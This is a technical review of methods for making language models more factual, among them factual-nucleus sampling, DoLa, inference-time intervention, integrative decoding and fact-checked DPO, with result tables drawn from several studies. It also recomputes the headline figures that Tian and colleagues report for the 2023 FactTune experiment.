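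Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, proposed narrowing the group as each sentence proceeds. In one of their examples, the words "Samuel Witwer's father is" commit the model to nothing false, and the error comes only with "a Lutheran minister". Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore allows more variety at the start of a sentence than at the end. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the share is

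$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

The decay factor $\lambda$ sets how quickly the group shrinks, and $\omega$ sets a minimum share to keep some variety. The share returns to $p$ after each full stop. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the share is 0.9 for the first token and 0.53 for the sixth, and it reaches the minimum at the twelfth. If each word of the Obama sentence is one token, the year is the sixth token, and the group contains only 1961.

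Lee and colleagues had models continue prompts about subjects with a known Wikipedia page. They calculated the share of named entities in each continuation, such as people and places, that didn't appear on the page. The table gives their results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and accurate prompts. Diversity measures how varied the wording is across ten continuations of a prompt.

| Decoding rule | Named-entity errors | Repetition | Diversity |
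|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, settings as above | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

Factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the errors that random choice had added. It was still slightly less accurate than greedy decoding, but its output was much less repetitive. Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary nucleus sampling with smaller fixed values of $p$, and found that it made more errors than their method at the same level of diversity.

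The error measure is crude because a name can appear on the right page and still be part of a false claim. On 200 continuations, the measure correlated at −0.77 with one expert's factuality judgments, but only at −0.46 with the majority vote of three annotators.

Narrowing the choice of tokens also doesn't help when the model's most probable token is wrong. With greedy decoding, a 530-billion-parameter model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Lee and colleagues got a much larger improvement by training further on Wikipedia. They put the page title before each sentence and computed the loss only on the second half of the sentence. This cut the smaller model's error rate from 42.1% to 23.6% under the same sampling rule.

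### DoLa: comparing an early layer with the last

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, can change which token ranks first. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the output of the one before. After the last layer, an output function turns the final output into a probability for every token. Because the output changes gradually from layer to layer, the same function also gives usable probabilities when applied to an earlier layer.

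In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) examined the next-word predictions at different layers of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The probabilities for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle layers. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the later layers contribute factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify their contribution.

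At each token, DoLa computes the final distribution $q_N$ and the distributions $q_j$ from a set of earlier layers $\mathcal{J}$. It selects the layer that differs most from the last one:

$$M = \arg\max_{j\in\mathcal{J}} \; \text{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Each possible next token $w$ then receives a score:

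$$F(w) = \begin{cases} \log q_N(w) - \log q_M(w) & \text{if } q_N(w) \ge \alpha \max_v q_N(v) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DoLa considers a token only if it passes a plausibility cut-off. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Chuang and colleagues used, the token's final-layer probability must be at least a tenth of the top token's. DoLa turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

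Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a slightly higher probability than any other next token. The numbers are invented, and every token not shown falls below the cut-off.

| Next token | Layer $M$ | Last layer | Difference of logarithms | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
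| Ballarat | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0 |

Greedy decoding would write "Sydney". DoLa favours "Canberra", because its probability grew sevenfold between the two layers while Sydney's barely changed. Ballarat's grew twentyfold, so without the cut-off DoLa would have chosen it despite its very low probability. The top token has a probability of 0.45, so the cut-off is 0.045, which excludes Ballarat. The cut-off also makes DoLa less likely to replace easy words. If "the" already had a high probability at an early layer, its difference of logarithms is close to zero, but few or no other tokens pass the cut-off.

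DoLa needs some preparation. Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose the range of layers it could select from. Upper layers worked best for short factual questions and lower layers for longer passages. Selecting a layer at random within the range gave worse results than ordinary decoding. The researchers also penalized repetition, because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps the subtraction but selects the layer using attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. One version selects the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, and another selects the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest tokens. On multiple-choice questions, these versions often beat DoLa when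 several answers counted as correct, but gave mixed results when only one did.

### Inference-time intervention: shifting the activations

Inference-time intervention (ITI) acts earlier, editing the model's activations before it computes probabilities for the next token. It is a decoding method only in the broad sense, because it works with any rule for choosing tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) after finding that a classifier reading a model's activations could often tell true answers from false ones, even on questions the model itself answered falsely.

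The method needs questions with answers that people have labelled true or false. Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and ran them through LLaMA-7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, units that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from the head's output at the answer's last token. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one was right on 83.3% of the answers it hadn't trained on.

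They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they averaged the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false ones, and took the direction from the false average to the true average. While the model writes, ITI moves the head's output $a_h$ in that direction at every token:

$$a_h \;\leftarrow\; a_h + \alpha\, s_h\, \theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction, $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$, which is unrelated to DoLa's cut-off, sets the strength of the shift. With $\alpha = 15$ and $s_h = 0.1$, the shift is 1.5.

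A stronger shift (a larger $\alpha$) makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, so the share of answers that are both true and informative rises with $\alpha$ and then falls. With Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, ITI raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the combined score for truth and informativeness rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%.

ITI applies the same shift for every token and subject. This may move the model away from popular myths in general, but the shift contains no information about any particular scientist's birth year, so ITI is better suited to TruthfulQA than to biographies.

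### Results on short questions and multiple choice

Most of the evidence for DoLa and ITI comes from short answers. On TruthfulQA questions that LLaMA-7B answered in its own words, DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 26.9% to 40.8%. Li and colleagues report 43.5% for ITI with the same model. But putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave 49.5% without changing decoding, and adding ITI raised that only to 51.4%.

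Some of DoLa's gain came from the model answering more questions. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 31.7% to 49.1%, although the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. It reduced the share of questions answered with "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative, from 38.1% to 8.2%.

Multiple-choice tests are even further from the task of writing a biography, because the model writes nothing. The program only compares the probabilities the model assigns to answers that somebody else wrote. This applies even to FACTOR, a benchmark that Chuang and colleagues use for long paragraphs. Each question gives a paragraph and four possible continuations, one of which is accurate. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on the Wikipedia questions from 58.6% to 62.2%, but LLaMA-65B's only from 72.2% to 72.4%. When a model writes a biography,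 it also decides which facts to mention, and each error becomes part of the text that it continues.

### Results on long answers

DoLa's advantage largely disappears when the model has to write the text itself. The table shows by how many percentage points each method raised or lowered precision compared with greedy decoding. The ranges cover the models in each experiment.

| Experiment | DoLa | Other methods |
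|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, biographies, six models | −1.3 to +0.5 | Integrative decoding: +1.1 to +15.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, LongFact, six models | −0.5 to +0.4 | Integrative decoding: +0.6 to +2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LongFact, five models | −0.7 to +0.5 | SLED: −0.5 to +0.9; ActLCD: +0.2 to +2.2 |
| *DHI*, FActScore biographies, one 7B chat model | −2.5 | ITI: −1.4; ICD: +2.5; DHI: +4.3 |

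The first two rows come from *Integrative Decoding*, by Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024). The biographies in that paper are lists of five achievements by a computer scientist, while the LongFact answers often exceed a thousand tokens. Cheng, Liang and colleagues conclude that DoLa has limited value for long, open-ended answers.

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DoLa's loss of precision on some models as significant. But precision fell by only 0.68 points for GLM-4 and 0.11 for Gemma 2, and it rose by about 0.4 points for the other three models. With only 120 prompts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The effect on detail was larger for Llama 3.1, whose answers went from about 118 supported claims to 107.

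Zhang and colleagues suspected that DoLa does harm by comparing layers at every token, including simple ones. Their method, ActLCD, uses a small controller to choose at each token between the comparison and the model's ordinary probabilities. They trained the controller by offline reinforcement learning on text with a label on each token. It first learns to imitate the labels, then learns from rewards based on them: +1 for using the comparison where it was needed, +2 for correctly leaving it off, −1 for using it needlessly and −5 for leaving it off where it was needed. The language model doesn't change, but the controller needs labeled data and a training run.

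ActLCD raised precision on all five models, but the gains varied a lot. Gemma 2 improved by only 0.2 points, while GLM-4 improved by 2.2. Part of GLM-4's gain may come from writing less, since its number of supported claims fell from about 123 to 115. With Llama 3.1, the number of supported claims rose from about 118 to 125.

The FActScore results in *DHI* (2026) are the least favourable to the older methods. Greedy decoding scored 63.8%, ITI 62.4% and DoLa 61.3%. The two methods that beat greedy decoding, ICD and DHI, subtract the predictions of a second model fine-tuned to hallucinate. Tokens that the second model also favours become less likely, much as "Sydney" does in the DoLa example. DHI, which induces more varied hallucinations, scored 68.1%, and its answers contained slightly more claims than those from greedy decoding (49.9 compared with 45.7).

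These scores exclude prompts that the model refused to answer. It answered 37.5% of the prompts with greedy decoding and 41.2% with DHI. Another method in the same experiment, which contrasted a 13B model with the 7B one, answered 74.2% but scored only 53.5%. It may have scored lower partly because it wrote biographies of obscure people for prompts that the other methods refused.

### Combining several drafts

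Integrative decoding, the method with the largest gains in the table, uses repetition across separate drafts rather than the network's internal workings. It is based on the assumption that a claim is more likely to be true if the model repeats it. Tian and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they ranked answers for DPO by consistency, but integrative decoding applies it while the model writes.

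The program first samples several drafts $r_1, \dots, r_k$ in answer to the prompt $x$. It then builds $k$ new prompts, each containing the original request, one draft and the request again. The model processes all of them at once, and the program selects the token with the highest total log-probability:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, [x;\, r_j;\, x]\big)$$

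Every copy continues from that same token, so the process produces a single answer. Suppose two drafts say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955 and one says 1951. The copies with the first two drafts each give 1955 a probability of 0.8 and 1951 a probability of 0.1. The copy with the third draft gives those years 0.2 and 0.7. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which gives $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ for 1955 and $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.007$ for 1951, so the program writes 1955.

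On the lists of achievements, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 42.0% with Llama 3 and from 37.2% to 52.4% with Gemma 2, but only from 16.2% to 17.3% with Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The method helped at every size, and larger models generally gained more.

The improvement on LongFact came more from recall than from precision. Gemma 2's precision rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, while its recall against a target of 128 supported claims rose from 58.3% to 69.7%. Other ways of combining drafts did worse on this measure. When Cheng and colleagues asked GLM-4 to reflect on its drafts and write a new answer from the reliable parts, precision rose by 1.5 points but recall fell by 25.9 points.

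### Time, preparation and access

The table compares what each method requires. A time of 1 means the same speed as greedy decoding.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual-nucleus sampling | next-token probabilities | choosing three settings | not reported |
| DoLa | outputs of early layers | choosing a range of layers on validation data | 1.01 to 1.08 (Chuang and colleagues); 1.02 to 1.56 (Zhang and colleagues) |
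| ITI | activations of attention heads | labelled answers and a probe for each head | close to 1, by calculation |
| ActLCD | outputs of early layers | labelled tokens and a trained controller | 1.07 to 1.62 |
| Integrative decoding | next-token probabilities | none beyond choosing the number of drafts | 11 with four drafts |

Chuang and colleagues describe the delay DoLa adds as negligible, and on their LLaMA models it was. Zhang and colleagues, who tested newer models, measured delays of 54% for Gemma 2 and 56% for GLM-4. They call ActLCD's overhead minimal because it takes only 3% to 5% longer than DoLa, but most of the delay comes from the layer comparison that both methods use.

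ITI adds almost no time because its shift never changes. A developer can store the shift in the model's bias terms, which are constants that the network adds at each layer, and then run the edited model as usual. This alters the weights but requires no further training.

Cheng and colleagues measured the elevenfold slowdown for integrative decoding on TruthfulQA, where they used four drafts. They used 16 for LongFact, which would require even more computation. Integrative decoding is still much faster than checking each claim in every draft against the others, which took 71 to 82 times as long as greedy decoding.

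People who use a commercial model through a company's interface often receive only the finished text, so they can't apply any of these methods as described. The company could, since it has the whole model. Factual-nucleus sampling and integrative decoding need the least access, since they require only the probabilities of the next token.

### Errors that decoding cannot correct

None of these methods checks a claim against an outside source. Huang notes that disagreement between layers does not show which answer is true, and that an answer's probability can grow from one layer to the next because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. In the Australian example, suppose the early layer had given Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.05, with the same final probabilities as before. Sydney's probability would then have grown ninefold and Canberra's hardly at all, so DoLa would give Sydney 89%.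 Integrative decoding has a similar weakness, because a misconception that appears in every draft will also appear in the final answer.

Missing knowledge is harder for decoding methods to overcome. If the training text never mentioned a scientist's birth year, no layer contains it, and comparing several drafts can at best show that they disagree about it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa also can't correct misinformation the model learned in training. The accurate choice in such cases is to leave the claim out, but DoLa only reranks the possible next words. Huang describes a method that adds predictions from a prompt telling the model to abstain, and gives them more weight when the model's other predictions show little confidence.

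Choosing one token at a time also makes early errors hard to fix. If a biography names the wrong university, better choices later may only produce a fluent description of that university. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) addresses this with beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel. The method ranks them by combining fluency with a signal of factual support from the model's activations, so it can drop a version whose later words score badly. Huang cautions that methods that can reconsider earlier words need to be compared at equal computing time, since ordinary decoding gets only one attempt.

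## What happened when RLHF, DPO and decoding were tested side by side?

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF, DPO on fact-checked pairs and two decoding methods, DoLa and inference-time intervention (ITI), in a single experiment. DPO had the highest precision on both biographies and medical questions. This is good evidence that DPO on fact-checked pairs can beat both decoding methods when training and testing cover the same kind of question. The experiment can't show that DPO is a better algorithm than RLHF, because the RLHF and DPO models also learned from different signals. DPO brought smaller gains in later tests on other models, and in one of them it performed about as well as ITI.

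### How the 2023 experiment worked

Tian and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-2. The models wrote short biographies of 59 well-known people and answered questions about 50 common medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. The training data covered other people and conditions.

Each model first underwent SFT on all the training answers, true and false alike. The SFT model was the common starting point for four versions:

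- **DoLa**, which favours tokens whose probability grew between an early layer and the last one.
- **ITI**, which shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements. Tian and colleagues found that direction using FActScore's verdicts on claims from the training answers.
- **DPO with Wikipedia scoring**, in which FActScore ranked the answers in each pair.
- **DPO with consistency scoring**, in which the ranking depended on how consistently a model answered questions about each claim. Llama-1 supplied these repeated answers even when the model in training was Llama-2.

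The Llama-2 comparison also included an RLHF model, Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences as a general assistant. Llama-1 had no RLHF version. FActScore graded all the answers, and on the medical questions a correct claim counted only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant.

### Results for Llama-2

The table gives the average number of correct and false claims per answer.

| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct / false | Precision | Medical: correct / false | Precision |
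|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| SFT with DoLa | 13.41 / 5.84 | 69.6% | 9.72 / 4.38 | 69.0% |
| SFT with ITI | 18.50 / 5.75 | 76.0% | 10.97 / 4.06 | 73.0% |
| RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| DPO, consistency scoring | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scoring | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |

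DPO with Wikipedia scoring was the only version that made more correct claims and fewer false ones than the SFT model on both tasks. Consistency scoring reduced false claims in the biographies by as much, but they also had slightly fewer correct claims than the SFT model's.

Llama-2-Chat made more correct claims per biography than the best DPO model (19.03 compared with 17.06), but it also made over four more false ones. On the medical questions, the DPO model made more correct claims and fewer false ones than Llama-2-Chat.

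The decoding methods were less consistent. With Llama-1, DoLa raised the precision of biographies from 56.8% to 75.4%, above ITI's 66.9%. With Llama-2 it made almost no difference, and ITI did better. On medical questions DoLa lowered Llama-1's precision from 63.0% to 57.6% but raised Llama-2's. DPO with Wikipedia scoring had the highest precision in all four combinations of model and task. With Llama-1 it reached 81.2% on biographies and 70.7% on medical questions.

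### Recomputing the headline gains

Tian and colleagues' summary claims that DPO reduced the factual error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. Both figures follow from the table if the error rate is one minus precision:

$$1 - \frac{1-0.895}{1-0.748} = 1 - \frac{0.105}{0.252} = 58\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{1-0.783}{1-0.636} = 1 - \frac{0.217}{0.364} = 40\%$$

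They also claim that DPO with Wikipedia scoring improved accuracy over RLHF and the decoding methods by at least 23% on biographies and 12% on medical questions. These two figures seem to use different measures. The 23% matches the reduction in error rate from DoLa's 24.6% to DPO's 18.8% with Llama-1, while the 12% matches the relative increase in precision from ITI's 63.3% to DPO's 70.7%, also with Llama-1. The 12% is too low to be a reduction in error rate, and it isn't the minimum relative increase in precision, because the increase over ITI with Llama-2 was only 7%.

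The table gives the smallest advantage of DPO with Wikipedia scoring over any RLHF or decoding result, using each measure consistently.

| Measure | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error rate | 24% | 20% |
| Relative increase in precision | 8% | 7% |
| Increase in percentage points | 5.8 | 5.3 |

All three rows describe nearly the same results. The reduction in the error rate looks largest because it is the improvement divided by a small number, the share of claims that were initially false.

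### The larger test at ICLR 2024

Tian and colleagues published a revised version of their preprint at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. It has 125 test biographies instead of 59 and 100 medical conditions instead of 50, with one test question for each condition. It also adds separate validation sets, which the preprint's description of the data does not include. Researchers use validation data to choose settings without looking at the test results.

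| Precision of Llama-2 7B | Biographies: preprint | Biographies: ICLR | Medical: preprint | Medical: ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| SFT with DoLa | 69.6% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| SFT with ITI | 76.0% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 74.8% | 77.4% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| DPO, consistency scoring | 84.6% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scoring | 89.5% | 88.0% | 78.3% | 80.9% |

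DPO with Wikipedia scoring kept its lead, but several other results changed. DoLa's gain on medical questions disappeared. Llama-2-Chat overtook ITI on biographies, where ITI's correct claims fell from 18.50 to 13.30. DPO with consistency scoring had led RLHF on biographies by almost ten points, but that lead shrank to less than one, and Llama-2-Chat made nearly twice as many correct claims (21.41 compared with 11.74). So the evidence that DPO produces more accurate biographies than RLHF now comes mostly from the version that used Wikipedia.

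Llama-1's results changed too. The SFT model's precision on biographies rose from 56.8% to 69.6%, which cut DoLa's improvement from 18.6 to 4.1 points. These shifts suggest that small differences between the baselines in the preprint were unreliable. Neither version's results tables include confidence intervals.

The new headline figures are a 53% reduction in the error rate on biographies and a 50% reduction on medical questions. The table supports the 50%, but not the 53%. Llama-2-Chat's error rate on biographies was 22.6% and the DPO model's was 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. Since 12.0% is 53% of 22.6%, the headline figure may be the share of errors that remained instead of the share that DPO removed.

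The minimum gains over the baselines, now stated as 11% and 13%, don't match the table exactly either. The smallest relative increases in precision are 10% on biographies and 17% on medical questions.

### Checks by people and by GPT-4

FActScore ranked the training pairs for the best DPO model and also graded its answers. The model might therefore have learned to write claims that score well, whether or not they are true. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the total and false claims.

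| Llama-1 7B | Graded by | SFT | DPO, Wikipedia scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | people | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore, same check | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Biographies | FActScore, preprint's main results | 56.8% | 81.2% |
| Medical | people | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FActScore, same check | 53.4% | 80.6% |
| Medical | FActScore, preprint's main results | 63.0% | 70.7% |

People also found a large improvement, 26 points on biographies and 18 on medical questions, so exploiting FActScore probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But FActScore rated the biographies about eight points higher than people did, and it overstated the improvement on medical questions.

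Each model's FActScore result in the human check differs from its main result by about ten points. In the ICLR version, Tian and colleagues partly explain this by adding that the check used only 25 answers per model. If, for illustration, precision varied between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 25 answers would have a standard error of 4 points, and a ten-point gap would be larger than chance usually produces.

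The sample might have contained people who were easier to write about, which would raise both biography scores. This explanation fits the medical scores less well, because the SFT model did worse in the sample than in the main results and the DPO model did better. The human-check table is also identical in the two versions, although the main results changed. The answers people checked may therefore have come from earlier models than those in the ICLR results, but Tian and colleagues do not discuss this.

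People graded only the SFT and DPO versions of Llama-1. Most of the side-by-side comparison therefore has no human check, including the results for DoLa, ITI, Llama-2-Chat and every other version of Llama-2.

As a further check, GPT-4 counted the errors in answers from the SFT model and both DPO models. Its average counts correlated closely with FActScore's, but there were only six averages to compare, from three models on two tasks. GPT-4 also rated answers from the DPO model with Wikipedia scoring as less conversational than the SFT model's for 77.5% of 40 questions with Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 questions with Llama-2.

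In their ICLR paper, Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the fluency of each method's answers with the SFT model's, using 100 samples. GPT-4 rated DPO with consistency scoring as more fluent 75% of the time, ITI 57%, DPO with Wikipedia scoring 33% and DoLa 16%. DPO with Wikipedia scoring was the most accurate method, but GPT-4 rated its text as less fluent than the SFT model's.

### Do the methods work better together?

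Developers can combine these methods. Tian and colleagues applied DPO and DoLa separately to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. The last row of the table shows a test they added for ICLR, in which the DPO training pairs came from the other task.

| Precision | Biographies: preprint | Biographies: ICLR | Medical: preprint | Medical: ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 74.8% | 77.4% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
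| with DoLa | 80.2% | 79.3% | 58.2% | 62.4% |
| with DPO, consistency scoring | 81.2% | 79.5% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| with DPO, Wikipedia scoring | 83.1% | 82.1% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| with DPO, Wikipedia scoring, other task | – | 79.6% | – | 63.5% |

DPO with Wikipedia scoring improved the RLHF model on both tasks, and in the preprint it raised the number of correct claims per biography from 19.03 to 19.94. But the resulting model was less precise than the SFT model trained with DPO, which reached 89.5% on biographies and 78.3% on medical questions. One possible reason is that Llama-1 wrote the answers in the dataset. The SFT model had already learned to imitate those answers, while Llama-2-Chat had its own style and would have had to learn from another model's text.

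Tian and colleagues also applied DoLa to models that had already undergone DPO with Wikipedia scoring.

| Precision without DoLa → with DoLa | Preprint | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 81.2% → 86.4% | 81.2% → 83.1% |
| Llama-1, medical | 70.7% → 76.7% | 74.6% → 78.5% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 89.5% → 86.5% | 88.0% → 87.3% |
| Llama-2, medical | 78.3% → 79.4% | 80.9% → 83.0% |

DoLa helped in the same three of the four cases in both versions. Tian and colleagues suggest that training and decoding may improve accuracy through complementary mechanisms, but note that their test was not comprehensive. Some of the improvement came with a loss of detail. In the preprint, adding DoLa to the Llama-1 biographies removed about two false claims per answer, but also more than two correct ones.

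Decoding methods may help newer models less. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that methods that change token probabilities add little to models that have already had alignment training. It notes that earlier studies tested these methods on base or lightly tuned models, with starting accuracies of 2% to 33%. It suggests that alignment training already provides many of the same gains. Llama-2-Chat fits this pattern in the ICLR results, where DoLa added only 1.9 points on biographies and 0.5 on medical questions.

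### Algorithm, signal and subject

The comparisons that start from the SFT model are the best controlled. DPO, DoLa and ITI all began with the same weights, so differences in earlier training can't explain the results. ITI and DPO with Wikipedia scoring also had the same source of information about which claims were true, but DPO used it to retrain the model, while ITI used it to apply a fixed shift to the model's activations. With Llama-2 in the ICLR results, DPO scored 17 points higher than ITI on biographies and 12 points higher on medical questions. DoLa used no fact-checks, so its lower scores partly reflect having less information.

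The comparison between DPO and RLHF changes the algorithm and the signal together:

| | Human preferences | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or other reinforcement learning | Llama-2-Chat | not tested |
| DPO | not tested | DPO with Wikipedia scoring |

Tian and colleagues compared two models that differed in both training algorithm and training signal, so Llama-2-Chat's advantage or disadvantage could come from reinforcement learning, from human preferences or from both. To isolate either factor, they would have needed two models that differed only in that factor.

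The models were also trained on different subjects. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to follow all kinds of instructions, whereas the DPO models were trained to write biographies or answer medical questions and then tested on the same task. The ICLR results give a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Adding DPO to Llama-2-Chat raised precision on biographies by 4.7 points when the training pairs were biographies, but by only 2.2 points when they were medical answers. On medical questions, the gains were 4.8 points with medical pairs and 1.6 with biographies. So a third to a half of the gain carried over to the other task. When DPO was trained on the other task, its lead over DoLa was only 0.3 points on biographies and 1.1 on medical questions.

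Other experiments have kept DPO but changed the training signal. Lin and colleagues found that DPO could raise or lower the precision of biographies, depending on which answers the preference pairs favoured. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports a similar contrast across seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Standard DPO often made the models less factual, raising the hallucination rate from 0.182 to 0.238 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.098 to 0.142 for Gemma-2-2B. F-DPO, a version that uses correctness labels, reduced the rate from 0.290 to 0.154 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.424 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B.

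F-DPO also adds a margin to the loss, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But standard DPO's failures show that DPO doesn't make a model more factual by itself. Much of FactTune's advantage over Llama-2-Chat therefore probably came from the fact-checks, although the 2023 experiment can't show how much.

### A test with fewer training examples

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, tested DPO and DoLa on 100 biographies, using the same two 7-billion-parameter models. (They are a different group from the developers of ActLCD.) They reran FactTune with consistency scoring and added their own scoring method, which asks a model whether each of its claims is true. They scored each claim by the probability that the model replies "True", then ranked the answers for DPO by their average claim score.

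The untrained model tended to be overconfident about its claims. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy on about 2.5 million true-or-false examples, built by comparing sampled answers with known correct ones. They used this copy only to score the training answers, not to write the biographies in the test.

| | Llama-1: correct / false | Precision | Llama-2: correct / false | Precision |
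|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.7 / 16.9 | 30.7% | 8.8 / 12.7 | 40.5% |
| DoLa | 7.5 / 13.7 | 33.9% | 8.7 / 11.9 | 39.0% |
| DPO, consistency scoring | 11.0 / 21.3 | 30.9% | 12.6 / 16.2 | 42.7% |
| DPO, self-evaluation | 6.2 / 13.2 | 31.3% | 8.5 / 11.2 | 42.7% |
| DPO, tuned self-evaluation | 8.5 / 13.5 | 38.3% | 12.1 / 14.4 | 46.5% |

DPO with consistency scoring did worse than DoLa on Llama-1 but better on Llama-2. On both models, it produced more correct claims than the base model, but also more false ones. DoLa left 28% of the Llama-2 prompts unanswered, while the DPO models answered almost all of them.

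Zhang and colleagues suggest that FactTune did worse here than in the original experiment because they trained it on far fewer prompts. They used 50 biography prompts, compared with 296 in the FactTune preprint and 288 in the ICLR version. The overall scores are probably also lower because Zhang and colleagues drew their subjects from the FActScore list, whereas Tian and colleagues chose well-known people. The experiment didn't include FactTune with Wikipedia scoring, the strongest version in 2023.

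The three DPO rows directly test the signal because they use the same algorithm and base model. Replacing consistency scoring with tuned self-evaluation raised precision by 7.4 points with Llama-1 and 3.8 with Llama-2. With Llama-2, untuned self-evaluation was no better than consistency scoring, so most of the benefit depended on teaching the scorer to judge claims more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues claim in their introduction that their method outperforms both ITI and DoLa on all three kinds of task, but they report no biography score for ITI. They also propose combining their method with DoLa, but they don't test the combination.

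### A test with reinforcement learning on fact-checks

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained by reinforcement learning with a factual reward, a kind of model that was missing in 2023. They compared it with DoLa, ITI and FactTune on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that had already had alignment training.

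In RLFH, the model writes an answer, splits it into statements and checks each one against Wikipedia passages. It also rates how informative each statement is on a scale of 1 to 5. As in Fine-Grained RLHF, PPO receives each reward at the end of the text it applies to, which in RLFH is a single statement.

For Llama, a correct statement receives a reward of 0.2 and a wrong one receives −2.2, before an adjustment for importance. These rewards alone would favour leaving out any statement with less than a 92% chance of being right. A separate reward for informative sentences lowers this threshold. For example, a sentence with one statement rated 4 receives an extra $1.2 \log 2 = 0.83$, so its total reward is +1.03 if the statement is correct and −1.37 if it is wrong, which lowers the threshold to 57%.

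The training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining several facts, so biographies were a new task, unlike in the 2023 experiment. The last column averages precision over biographies, HotpotQA and SQuADv2, another question set.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies: correct / false | Answered | Precision, biographies | Precision, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.6 / 12.5 | 84% | 48.7% | 63.9% |
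| DoLa | 15.6 / 20.4 | 84% | 39.9% | 54.6% |
| ITI | 19.1 / 16.1 | 90% | 51.2% | 64.6% |
| FactTune with DPO | 18.1 / 12.3 | 85% | 50.6% | 64.5% |
| FactTune with SFT only | 5.7 / 4.0 | 99% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
| RLFH (PPO) | 17.3 / 11.0 | 79% | 55.8% | 68.6% |

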